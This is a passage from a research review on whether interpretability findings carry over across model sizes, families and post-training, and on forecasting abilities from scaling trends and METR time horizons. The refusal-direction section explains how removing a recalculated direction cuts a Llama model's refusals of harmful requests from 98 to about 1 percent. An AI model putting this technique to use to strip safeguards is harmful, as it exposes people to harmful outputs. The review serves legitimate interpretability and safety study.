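In all four sizes, heads with high scores emerged after about 1,000 steps. Across all copies and sizes, the number of training steps alone explained 95 percent of the variation in the highest score. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between copies of the same size and 0.95 between copies of different sizes. Larger models formed these heads slightly earlier and more quickly, and reached higher scores. The 0.95 correlation does not reflect the higher scores, because correlation ignores differences in the curves' height.

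The previous-token heads were less consistent in where they formed. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 in some copies and in layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, but no dependable location.

Trott measured only attention. He didn't remove the heads to see what they contribute, so his experiment shows when an attention pattern appears but not whether the model depends on it.

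### Attention architecture and model size

The studies of Pythia compare models with the same design, whereas *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which uses a different kind of attention. In Pythia, each head has its own queries, keys and values (the values are what the head copies once it has found a match). In Qwen2.5, groups of heads share one set of keys and values. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has 28 heads per layer but only four such sets, so seven heads share each set.

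Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80 percent of its performance on a task. The table gives the number of heads removed. Every model in a family knew the facts used.

| Model | Indirect object | Repeated random tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
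| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The two families differ from each other much more than models of different sizes within either family do. Venkatesh concludes that attention architecture predicts circuit concentration better than model size does, and that large models with shared keys and values may be easier to study than researchers assume.

The evidence for this is weak. In Qwen, removing one shared set of keys and values disables several heads at once, so one removal there isn't equivalent to one in Pythia. The families also differ in training data and tokenizer, which Venkatesh acknowledges. In the two larger Qwen models, the decisive component for indirect objects and facts was in the first layer, which does essential processing on any input. Venkatesh's controls removed components in other layers, so they don't rule out that damaging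 the first layer would ruin almost any task. For facts in the smallest Qwen model, Venkatesh reports eight removals in the text but one in the table. Venkatesh also found no working induction circuit in Pythia 160M, where Tigges and colleagues found induction heads at work.

Venkatesh found that the most important attention head for identifying indirect objects stayed at a similar relative depth across sizes of Pythia but not of Qwen2.5. In Pythia, it was in layer 8 of 12, then 12 of 24, then 16 of 32, which is between half and two-thirds of the way up each time. In Qwen2.5, it was in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the two larger ones, so its position in the smallest model would have been a misleading guide to where to look in the next.

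### Heads that look right but don't matter

Many comparisons between models identify attention heads by what they attend to. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested whether heads found this way are the ones a model uses. The three models tested each run about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary transformers trained on different data, and OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters in total.

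For each model and task, Xu removed heads with the expected attention pattern. As a control, Xu removed equal numbers of random heads from the same layers, in ten different draws. The table shows the change in accuracy on indirect objects, in percentage points.

| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
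| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

All three models almost always prefer the right name to the wrong one, but each depends on a different type of head. Xu found similar differences on three other tasks. In one, the prompt states where two people live and then asks about one of them. Removing the five Pythia heads that seemed best suited to this task raised accuracy from 49 to 86 percent. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token, which apparently interfered with the answer.

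The name-mover result seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found name movers important in Pythia models of this size, but another of Xu's experiments reduces the conflict. When Xu removed Pythia's name-mover and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points, compared with 33 for S-inhibition heads alone, and the model came to prefer the wrong name. The name movers therefore seem to act partly as a backup, and removing them alone causes no loss because other components compensate.

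Some effects also don't show up in accuracy. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy but shrank the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. A developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed how close the model was to failing.

Xu's models are all about the same size, so the results concern differences in training and architecture rather than scale. They still limit what anyone can conclude from attention patterns alone, including those in Trott's experiment. If a head in the next model attends to the expected places, that is a reason to remove it and measure the effect, which may be zero or even an improvement.

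### Several circuits behind one task

All of these comparisons treat each model as having one circuit per task. Méloux and colleagues had already shown that many circuit explanations can fit a single network. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, raise the separate problem that a model may process different examples of the same task in different ways.

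Researchers measured how faithful a circuit is by disabling everything outside it. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the full model, and 0 means that it does no better than the model does with the circuit disabled too. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task that asks which object is in which box. A circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A high score therefore doesn't show that there is only one mechanism, because a circuit can contain two and score well on both tasks.

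Rai and colleagues then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the wording, complexity or subject matter, and checked whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They tested 136 pairs of variants in GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
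| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |

When only one circuit transfers, it may contain everything the other variant needs, or the two mechanisms may partly overlap. The object's position alone made a large difference. In the Qwen model, a circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

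The repeated-sequence task, which induction heads perform, transferred in every case. The indirect object task did not always transfer, even though Tigges and colleagues found a stable algorithm for it. They used 70 sentences from one generator, so they may have tracked one of several mechanisms as the model grew. If a larger model uses a different mechanism for more of its examples, a circuit found on the old examples can look unchanged while explaining less of the model's behavior.

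### Which kinds of correspondence carried over

Of the five axes on which Trott proposes to compare circuits, the time at which a mechanism appears carried over best.

| Axis | Across sizes of Pythia | Across model families |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Induction heads and most steps of the indirect object circuit recur, but induction heads lose importance for few-shot learning | Induction heads recur; the heads behind other tasks differ |
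| Developmental | Strong: important heads form after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens | Olsson and colleagues saw similar timing in their own models |
| Positional | Only a rough region of the network | Weak |
| Relational | The order of steps held for indirect objects | GPT-2 appears to connect induction heads differently |
| Configurational | Not tested | Not tested |

The Pythia models agree on timing, but they all trained on the same text, and Chen and colleagues showed that the choice of text can change when induction heads form. Timing also matters less to a developer who already has the finished model than to one watching it train.

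The studies support predicting that the next model will have heads that copy repeated sequences, but not how much a particular task will depend on them. In Yin and Steinhardt's removal experiments, that dependence changed between models with 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

These models are far smaller than frontier models. Olsson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that frontier models could have trillions of parameters, but the largest model in which any of these researchers disabled components has 8 billion. Venkatesh cites a 2023 study by Lieberum and colleagues that applied the same methods to DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. The methods still worked, but the researchers only partly understood what the components they found did. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can already do, and think harder tasks, which allow more kinds of solution, may well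 follow different trends.

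## Mechanisms before and after post-training

The Pythia models are base models, meaning they have had no training after pretraining, so comparisons of their circuits leave out the later training that turns a base model into a product. Much recent progress comes from that later training. Alibaba's base model Qwen2.5-32B solves 61 percent of a standard set of 500 competition math problems. Another team trained it further with reinforcement learning, and that version solves 96 percent with the same number of weights (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026).

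A developer that plans to post-train an existing base model can study that model before the release exists. However, the base model's behavior is often a poor guide to the release's behavior. In one test, the base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused 21 percent of harmful requests, while the instruction-tuned version refused 98 percent. A mechanism that post-training does not change would be a better guide, because researchers could study it in the base model and expect to find it in every release built on that model.

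### Stored facts and the truth direction

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li et al., 2025) compares where base and post-trained models store facts, how they represent truth and refusal, and what controls their confidence. It mainly studies Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each, it examines the developer's finished version (Instruct) and a version post-trained only on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT).

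To locate facts, they used activation patching on pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched from the true statement into the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and recorded

ln [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

for the model's verdict. The locations with high values formed a map for each model. For Llama, the maps of the base and Instruct versions had correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. The method may overstate the agreement a little, because the researchers set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing. At a few locations, the two maps still differed by half the scale.

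Du and colleagues also copied activations between the base and post-trained models. This almost always worked from the base model to the post-trained one, but often failed in the other direction. The post-trained model can therefore still use the base model's representation of a fact, but it has also developed representations that the base model can't use. A researcher who studied only the base model would have a correct but incomplete picture of the post-trained model.

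The truth direction, calculated as in Marks and Tegmark's work, also persisted through post-training. On six test datasets, probes fitted on the base version of Llama classified the Instruct version's activations with accuracy within four percentage points of probes fitted on the Instruct version itself, and sometimes did better. Steering the Instruct model with the base model's direction had nearly the same effect as steering it with its own. The effects never differed by more than 0.04 on a scale where 1 means a complete reversal of the model's verdict.

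These were short, unambiguous statements. Ying and colleagues found that probes transferred less well to sycophantic lies in chat models than in versions without post-training. Post-training can apparently leave the direction for plain facts in place while changing how the model represents other kinds of falsehood.

### The refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues' method for finding the refusal direction is simple. Researchers send a model harmful and harmless requests, here 128 of each, and calculate

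r = average activation for harmful requests − average activation for harmless requests

They do this at every layer and at several token positions and keep the most effective candidate. To test it, they add r to the activations on harmless requests. On harmful requests, they remove the component along r at all layers, using the same projection as in the part-of-speech deletion experiments.

Du and colleagues took the direction from each version of Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on the other versions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. They counted an answer as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't".

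| Model steered | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused, direction removed | Harmless requests refused, direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No steering | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No steering | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No steering | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
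| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction made the SFT model refuse most harmless requests but had almost no effect on the Instruct model. Its cosine similarity with the directions from both post-trained versions was very low. Smaller tests on a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 supported the same conclusion. However, Kissane and colleagues had earlier found that a direction from an instruction-tuned model does produce refusals in its base model. Some of the mechanism for refusing therefore seems to exist before post-training.

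A different group trained the SFT model from the same base as Meta's Instruct model, so it is not an earlier version of it. Removing the SFT model's refusal direction from the Instruct model still cut refusals from 98 to 36 percent. The two post-trained models resemble each other more than either resembles the base model, perhaps because they learned to refuse from similar examples.

In Trott's terms, the refusal direction matches between versions functionally but not configurationally, so researchers need to recalculate it for each release, which takes only a few hundred prompts. A developer who tested the Instruct model's safeguards with the base model's direction could seriously overestimate them, because the model would still refuse 95 percent of harmful requests, while an attacker who recalculated the direction could cut that to about 1 percent.

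Post-training can also leave an unwanted mechanism intact and work around it. Du and colleagues cite a study by Lee and colleagues of a model trained on pairs of better and worse answers to avoid toxic text. The components that promote toxic words were still there, but training had made many small changes elsewhere that kept the model from activating them. A behavioral test would show only that the model had stopped producing toxic text. Later training that disturbed those changes might bring the toxic text back.

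### Confidence changed although its known mechanism did not

Instruction-tuned models tend to be overconfident compared with their base models. One possible cause is entropy neurons in the last layer, which scale the scores of all candidate tokens up or down together without changing their order. If there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. Halving both scores lowers this to 0.73.

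Du and colleagues identified ten entropy neurons in each model. The base and post-trained lists overlapped heavily, and the shared neurons had very similar weights. The researchers concluded that entropy neurons don't explain the change in confidence. They compared weights rather than how strongly the neurons fire, so the same neurons may still play some part. Either way, someone who had found these neurons in the base model and expected confidence to stay the same because the neurons did would have been wrong. Measuring the confidence of earlier instruction-tuned models would have given a better forecast.

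### A direction for backtracking

Reasoning models write out long solutions before answering, and they often backtrack, abandoning one approach to try another. Base models rarely do this. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the origin of backtracking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is Llama-3.1-8B after distillation, meaning training on reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

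They collected 300 of the distilled model's solutions and had GPT-4o mark where the model backtracked. They then ran the same text through both the distilled model and its base model. For each model, they took the average activation shortly before backtracking, usually 8 to 13 tokens earlier, and subtracted the overall average. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, whereas two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

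When Ward and colleagues added the base model's direction to the distilled model's activations, words such as "wait" and "hmm" became much more common. The effect was about as strong as with the distilled model's own direction, but neither direction produced backtracking in the base model. So the base model already represented something that the distilled model came to use as a signal to backtrack. The direction doesn't simply raise the probability of the word "wait". The researchers think it represents a more abstract concept, which they haven't identified.

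This supports the idea of reuse but shows that forecasting from it is hard. A researcher who had only the base model could have steered with this direction and seen no backtracking. The direction was also active in many passages without backtracking, and the distilled model sometimes backtracked without it, so it is at most one part of the mechanism. Random noise also increased backtracking somewhat. Ward and colleagues studied a single model and call their result an existence proof.

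### Rebuilding a reasoning model from its base

Venhoff and colleagues asked how much of a reasoning model's advantage they could reproduce by steering its base model. They compared nine pairs of base and reasoning models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Four of the reasoning models, the Open-Reasoner-Zero series, were trained with reinforcement learning alone, and four were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The last, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, was trained on examples of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning.

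The method has three stages:

1. The researchers train a very small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. It has only 5 to 15 entries, each of which stands for one type of reasoning step, such as checking a result.
2. For each type of step, they find a direction that makes the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would write. A small network sets the strength.
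3. The base model then solves new problems. Wherever the reasoning model would choose a different token, the autoencoder identifies the type of step, and the researchers add the matching direction to the base model's activations.

They call the result a hybrid model and score it by the share of the gap that it closes:

(hybrid accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning model's accuracy − base accuracy)

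On the 500 competition problems, for example, the 32B base model solved 61.1 percent, the hybrid 81.8 percent and the reinforcement-learning model 95.8 percent. The hybrid closed 60 percent of the gap between the other two. The table gives this share for school word problems, the competition problems, and 1,000 further problems from the same source as the competition problems.

| Training | Size | Word problems | Competition problems | Further problems |
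|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5B | 83% | 95% | 107% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5B | 71% | 83% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7B | 88% | 50% | 49% |
| Reinforcement learning | 32B | 94% | 60% | 49% |
| Distillation | 1.5B | −3% | 6% | −9% |
| Distillation | 8B | −3% | 1% | −6% |
| Distillation | 14B | 22% | 18% | 15% |
| Distillation | 32B | 32% | 15% | 13% |
| Both (QwQ) | 32B | 29% | 14% | 16% |

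The reinforcement-learning models average about 76 percent. The paper reports 11 percent for the distilled models, although the twelve figures in its table average closer to 8. QwQ averages about 20 percent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps its base model can already perform, while distillation also teaches new steps.

The controls are good evidence that the directions matter. In the two reinforcement-learning models that the researchers tested further, the hybrid closed about 77 percent of the gap. It closed 20 to 28 percent when they chose the type of step at random, and it did worse than the base model when they used random directions of the same length. Steering affected only 5 to 12 percent of the tokens in the four reinforcement-learning pairs, so the directions can't have determined the answers word by word.

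On both sets of harder problems, steering closed at least 83 percent of the gap for the two smaller reinforcement-learning models but only 49 to 60 percent for the two larger ones, a difference the averages hide. Reinforcement learning had also improved the larger models far more. On the competition problems, the 0.5B model gained 9 points, and steering reproduced nearly all of them. The 32B model gained 35 points, and steering did not reproduce 14 of them. The reuse account therefore explains the smallest share of the improvement in the models that improved most, though better steering might close more of the gap.

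Ward and colleagues studied backtracking in the same 8B distilled model. Its base model contained a direction that backtracking came to depend on, yet when Venhoff and colleagues steered the base model, they reproduced essentially none of the gain. Finding one reused part is therefore weak evidence of how much of a new ability is reuse. Venhoff and colleagues caution that their steering method may work worse for distilled models.

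The hybrid also can't serve as a forecast, because it needs the finished reasoning model at every token to decide where to steer and toward which type of step. If Venhoff and colleagues are right, reinforcement learning supplies this timing, which researchers can't determine from the base model beforehand.

### The few decisions that reinforcement learning changes

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea using only the models' outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics, which raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the trained model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's.

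The inserted tokens made up about 4 percent of the text and raised accuracy to 18.4 percent, which recovered 90.5 percent of the gain (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 109 percent). On the 500 competition problems, the same procedure recovered 107 percent of the gain for this model, 89 percent for Qwen3-8B and 87 percent for Llama-3.2-3B.

The solutions averaged about 6,200 tokens, so changing 4 percent of the tokens gave the base model roughly 250 tokens of help in each solution. Every insertion also affected what the base model wrote afterward, and the solutions became nearly twice as long. Starting the base model's answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening word, recovered 35 percent of the gain. But a rule that inserted "Wait" at typical places cut accuracy to 4.5 percent, less than half the base model's accuracy without help. In a sample of successful solutions, about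 three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary content words. The borrowed tokens therefore supplied some of the substance of the solutions as well as the timing, so this result is weaker evidence than the steering experiment that the base model already had the necessary skills.

Developers might be able to forecast which problems a model will solve reliably after reinforcement learning by sampling many answers from the base model. When Zhang and colleagues allowed 256 attempts at each problem, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems at least once and the trained model solved 61.4 percent. Training had made correct solutions much more frequent without extending the set of problems the model could solve within that many attempts. This evidence is behavioral, so it requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Zhang and colleagues caution that a limited number of attempts can't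 reveal everything a model can do. When they inserted the trained model's choices into the base model's text, 256 attempts solved 67.5 percent of the problems, more than the trained model solved on its own.

### Reinforcement learning on a model that already reasons

Reuse can also happen between two stages of post-training. Alibaba's Qwen3 models have one mode for reasoning at length before answering and another for answering directly. Some developers apply reinforcement learning in the direct mode and report better accuracy. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, did this with the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models and tested whether the main effect of the training was to partly switch the reasoning mode back on.

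The 8B model's accuracy in the direct mode rose from 17 to 43 percent on 90 AIME problems, compared with 74 percent for the original model's reasoning mode. To find the cause, the researchers identified eight directions per layer that best separated the two modes in the original model. They then reset the trained model's activations along these directions to their original values while it wrote its answers. In this experiment, accuracy fell from 41 to 24 percent, which removed 75 percent of the gain. Resetting the eight directions along which activations vary most removed only 22 percent, and resetting eight random directions had almost no effect. Copying the trained model's values into the original model transferred half of the gain.

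The prompts for the two modes differ only in a few tokens at the end, which form an empty reasoning section that marks the reasoning as finished. Zhu and colleagues found that the attention heads that contributed most to the change in activations were among the 5 percent that attend most to these tokens. In both the 4B and the 8B model, the most important was head 19 of layer 18. Because the numbering of heads is arbitrary in independently trained networks, this match would be very unlikely if the two models had no common origin. The match may reflect how Alibaba built these models more than what any two models of different sizes share.

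The reset is stronger causal evidence of reuse than the cosine similarities in the other studies, but Zhu and colleagues started from models that could already reason. Their results support the prediction that further training will bring out skills already present after earlier post-training, though they don't show where those skills came from.

### Representations that move during a single answer

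Most of the directions described so far come from short prompts. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) studied QwQ-32B on puzzles that require moving blocks from one arrangement to another. In a harder version, unrelated words replace the names of the actions, so "pick up" becomes "attack". QwQ solves 96 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 35 percent in one renamed version, where it typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens.

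During these long solutions, the activations for "attack" gradually came to resemble those for words that stood for the same action in other versions of the puzzle. The similarity leveled off after about 7,000 tokens. The researchers then inserted representations from late in successful solutions into the early part of new ones. Accuracy rose by up to ten percentage points for some sets of names, though the average increase was smaller, and random vectors also helped somewhat in the early layers. The late representations therefore seem to contribute to solving the puzzle.

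A direction that researchers fit on short prompts may thus fit badly thousands of tokens into an answer, even if the weights haven't changed. Such mismatches can arise within a single model as well as between models. Du and colleagues identified refusals by the opening words of each answer, so their results don't show whether the refusal direction keeps its effect through long reasoning.

The base model showed nearly the same shift when it read QwQ's solutions, only slightly more slowly. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that large language models can generally adapt their representations to context, and that reasoning models differ because they write enough text to benefit from it. This is another case of reuse, but what carries over is a process that changes representations, so a snapshot of the base model's directions would not capture it.

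### When post-training changes the circuits

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared circuits before and after post-training for reasoning and found attention heads that were active only afterward. To check their importance, the researchers zeroed the outputs of about 5 to 10 heads at a time and retested the model on reasoning problems. They describe post-training as strengthening particular heads. That is compatible with reuse, since a head can already have a function in the base model but be too weak to appear in its circuit until training amplifies it.

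A more drastic kind of post-training changes how a model generates text. For example, developers can retrain an ordinary left-to-right model as a masked diffusion model, which starts with hidden tokens and fills them in over several rounds, so it can use text on both sides of a gap. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compared two such models with their originals, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. For each task, the researchers used 500 examples that both models in a pair solved, and estimated the 1,000 most important connections in each model. They also calculated the average layer of the important components, weighted by importance.

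| Task | Share of connections in common, Qwen | Average layer before and after, Qwen | Share in common, LLaMA | Average layer before and after, LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 19% | 17.5 → 20.4 | 9% | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 29% | 18.7 → 14.4 | 5% | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 23% | 13.7 → 3.8 | 2% | 13.1 → 3.9 |
| Combining numbers to reach a target | 1% | 16.5 → 4.8 | 3% | 17.1 → 5.3 |

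The share is the number of connections on both lists as a percentage of the number on at least one. For the Qwen pair, that works out to about 320 shared connections on indirect objects and only 16 on the number task. Kong and colleagues conclude that retraining preserves circuits for tasks that depend only on earlier text and reorganizes them for tasks that depend on the whole sequence. The change in depth supports this in both pairs. The shares separate the tasks less clearly, because the Qwen pair kept more connections for filling in phrases than for indirect objects, and the LLaMA pair kept few for any task.

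Removing the connections that the two Qwen models shared on the indirect-object task lowered accuracy to 28 percent, while removing the same number of other connections left it at about 92 percent. This kind of retraining changes the objective, the data and the way the model generates text together, so the experiment can't show which of these changes altered the circuits. It does show that a retrained model can use a different mechanism from the model it started from, even on examples that both get right.

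### How far the reuse claim extends

The evidence that post-trained models reuse existing mechanisms is strongest where post-training changes the model least. Facts and the truth direction carried over well in models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and brief reinforcement learning mostly drew on existing skills. Two of the studies on reasoning, by Ward and colleagues and Venhoff and colleagues, share authors and use similar steering methods, so they aren't fully independent. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different method that didn't examine the models' internals.

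None of these studies examined a frontier model. The largest models had 32 billion parameters, and several of the reasoning models were distilled, meaning they learned from another model's text rather than by trial and error. Zhu and colleagues examined the effects of only 67 training steps, and Zhang and colleagues examined 460. Both teams rewarded only correct answers to mathematics problems, and Venhoff and colleagues also used mathematical tests. Developers may train frontier models for much longer and on tasks that require steps rarely found in pretraining text, which would leave the models less to reuse. Outsiders usually can't check, because the developers of most leading commercial models release neither the base weights nor the finished ones.

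Developers could test the claim on a single long reinforcement-learning run by saving copies of the model along the way and steering the base model to try to match each one. If steering reproduces a steady share of the gain as training continues, the base model is a good place to look for the next release's mechanisms. If the share falls, as it did on harder problems between the smaller and larger Open-Reasoner-Zero models, findings from the base model will become less useful as training gets longer.

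## Behavioral trends across model generations

Steering a base model can show how much of a later gain it could already achieve, but most forecasts of the next release extend the trend in past models' scores without looking inside a model. This has worked best for a model's average error in predicting text. Specific abilities are harder to forecast this way, and so is behavior such as flattery, which developers deliberately change.

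### Scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell as a power law in compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training:

L = A / C^k

Here C is the compute, and A and k are constants. Taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line,

ln L = ln A − k ln C

so researchers can train a series of small models with one recipe, fit the line, and read off the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. Kaplan and colleagues found a k of about 0.05. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a reduction of 11 percent. Some of these trends span more than seven orders of magnitude, as Canale (2026) notes in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*.

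The method's best-known success is GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report describes using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict its final loss on a collection of code, and the measured loss was close to the prediction. By comparison, the Pythia models in which Yin and Steinhardt compared circuits differed in size by a factor of about 100. Extending the trend line also doesn't require knowing why it is straight. Superposition is only one of the proposed explanations.

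A scaling trend fitted to models trained one way can give wrong predictions for models trained another way. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train a larger network. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that network size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model trained with about the same compute. Extrapolating the trend from models trained the earlier way would have predicted too high a loss for the compute used to train Chinchilla.

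### Abilities that don't follow the loss

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall smoothly while one ability appears suddenly or gets worse. In 2022, Wei and colleagues collected many tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. They called these emergent abilities and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models.

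Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is 20 tokens long and counts only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p^20:

| Accuracy per token | Share of answers fully right |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

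Accuracy per token rises steadily, but a score that gives no partial credit stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues used scores that gave partial credit, many of these jumps became gradual improvements.

That helps a forecaster who knows which smooth score to track, but a user who needs a correct sum still sees a jump. Some jumps also remain with continuous scores. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that models scored this way stayed at chance on certain tasks until their loss fell below a threshold. A forecaster can find such a threshold only after some models have passed it.

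On other tasks, larger models did worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. McKenzie and colleagues held a contest to find such tasks and published eleven in 2023. In one, the prompt gives examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then asks whether someone was right to take a good bet that happened to lose. Larger models were more likely to judge the bet by its result.

That trend did not continue on most tasks when Jason Wei and colleagues tested models with up to 540 billion parameters. Only four of the eleven tasks still showed inverse scaling, and on six others, scores fell at first and then rose again. OpenAI reported a similar reversal for GPT-4 on the betting task. One explanation is that small models miss the pattern in the examples, medium-sized ones learn the misleading shortcut, and the largest work out whether the bet was good. If so, the falling scores reflected how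 well models had learned the shortcut, and extrapolating from them was a poor way to predict how larger models would perform.

Truthfulness changed in a similar way. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans found that the largest models were the least truthful on questions that invite popular misconceptions. Canale gave the Qwen2.5 base models the same questions in a two-choice format. False answers fell from 53 percent in the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, to 12 percent in the largest, with 72 billion. Canale didn't check whether the questions had leaked into the training text, so size may not fully explain the drop.

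### Predicting benchmark scores from release dates

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, so forecasters often use the release date instead. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each to earlier releases and predicting later ones. The two best methods first estimate a model's general ability z from its release date and then convert it into a score:

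z = c · date + d

score = σ(g · z + h)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the score between 0 and 1, and c, d, g and h are fitted. The typical error was 8.2 percentage points when z measured what several benchmarks have in common. It was 9.5 points when z was the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Predicting scores directly from dates gave a typical error of 12.5 points.

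Pimpale and colleagues forecast how many of the real software bugs in SWE-bench Verified models would be able to fix by January 2026. They predicted 54 percent for a model in a simple setup and 87 percent for one in the best available setup. Anthropic reported about 81 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the higher forecast was fairly close. The researchers had expected their forecasts to be too low, if anything, because the method ignored gains from longer reasoning.

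The software around a model can affect its score as much as the model itself. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of these problems in the researchers' simple setup and 62.2 percent in the best public one. Trends in published scores therefore reflect progress in both models and software.

### How METR measures time horizons

Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 percent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, avoids this limit by measuring a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a predicted 50 percent chance of completing. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the time horizon measures a task's difficulty rather than how long the model takes, and that models often finish much faster than people.

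Each model attempts each task several times. METR then fits

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 percent horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's figures give a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours and an 80 percent horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. A model with a 12-hour horizon can therefore still fail a fifth of the tasks that take a person little more than an hour.

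METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon h against release date, which assumes that the horizon doubles at regular intervals. This exponential trend fit the data for models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve did.

### One extrapolation

In January 2026, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a horizon of 320 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 73 days later. If the horizon doubles every D days, the forecast for Opus 4.6 is

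320 × 2^(73/D) minutes

METR's estimate of D depends on which models it includes:

| Models included | Doubling time | Forecast for Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 6.9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 7.9 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 9.4 hours |

METR measured about 12 hours, more than any of these forecasts. Growth from 320 minutes to 12 hours in 73 days would mean a doubling time of about 62 days.

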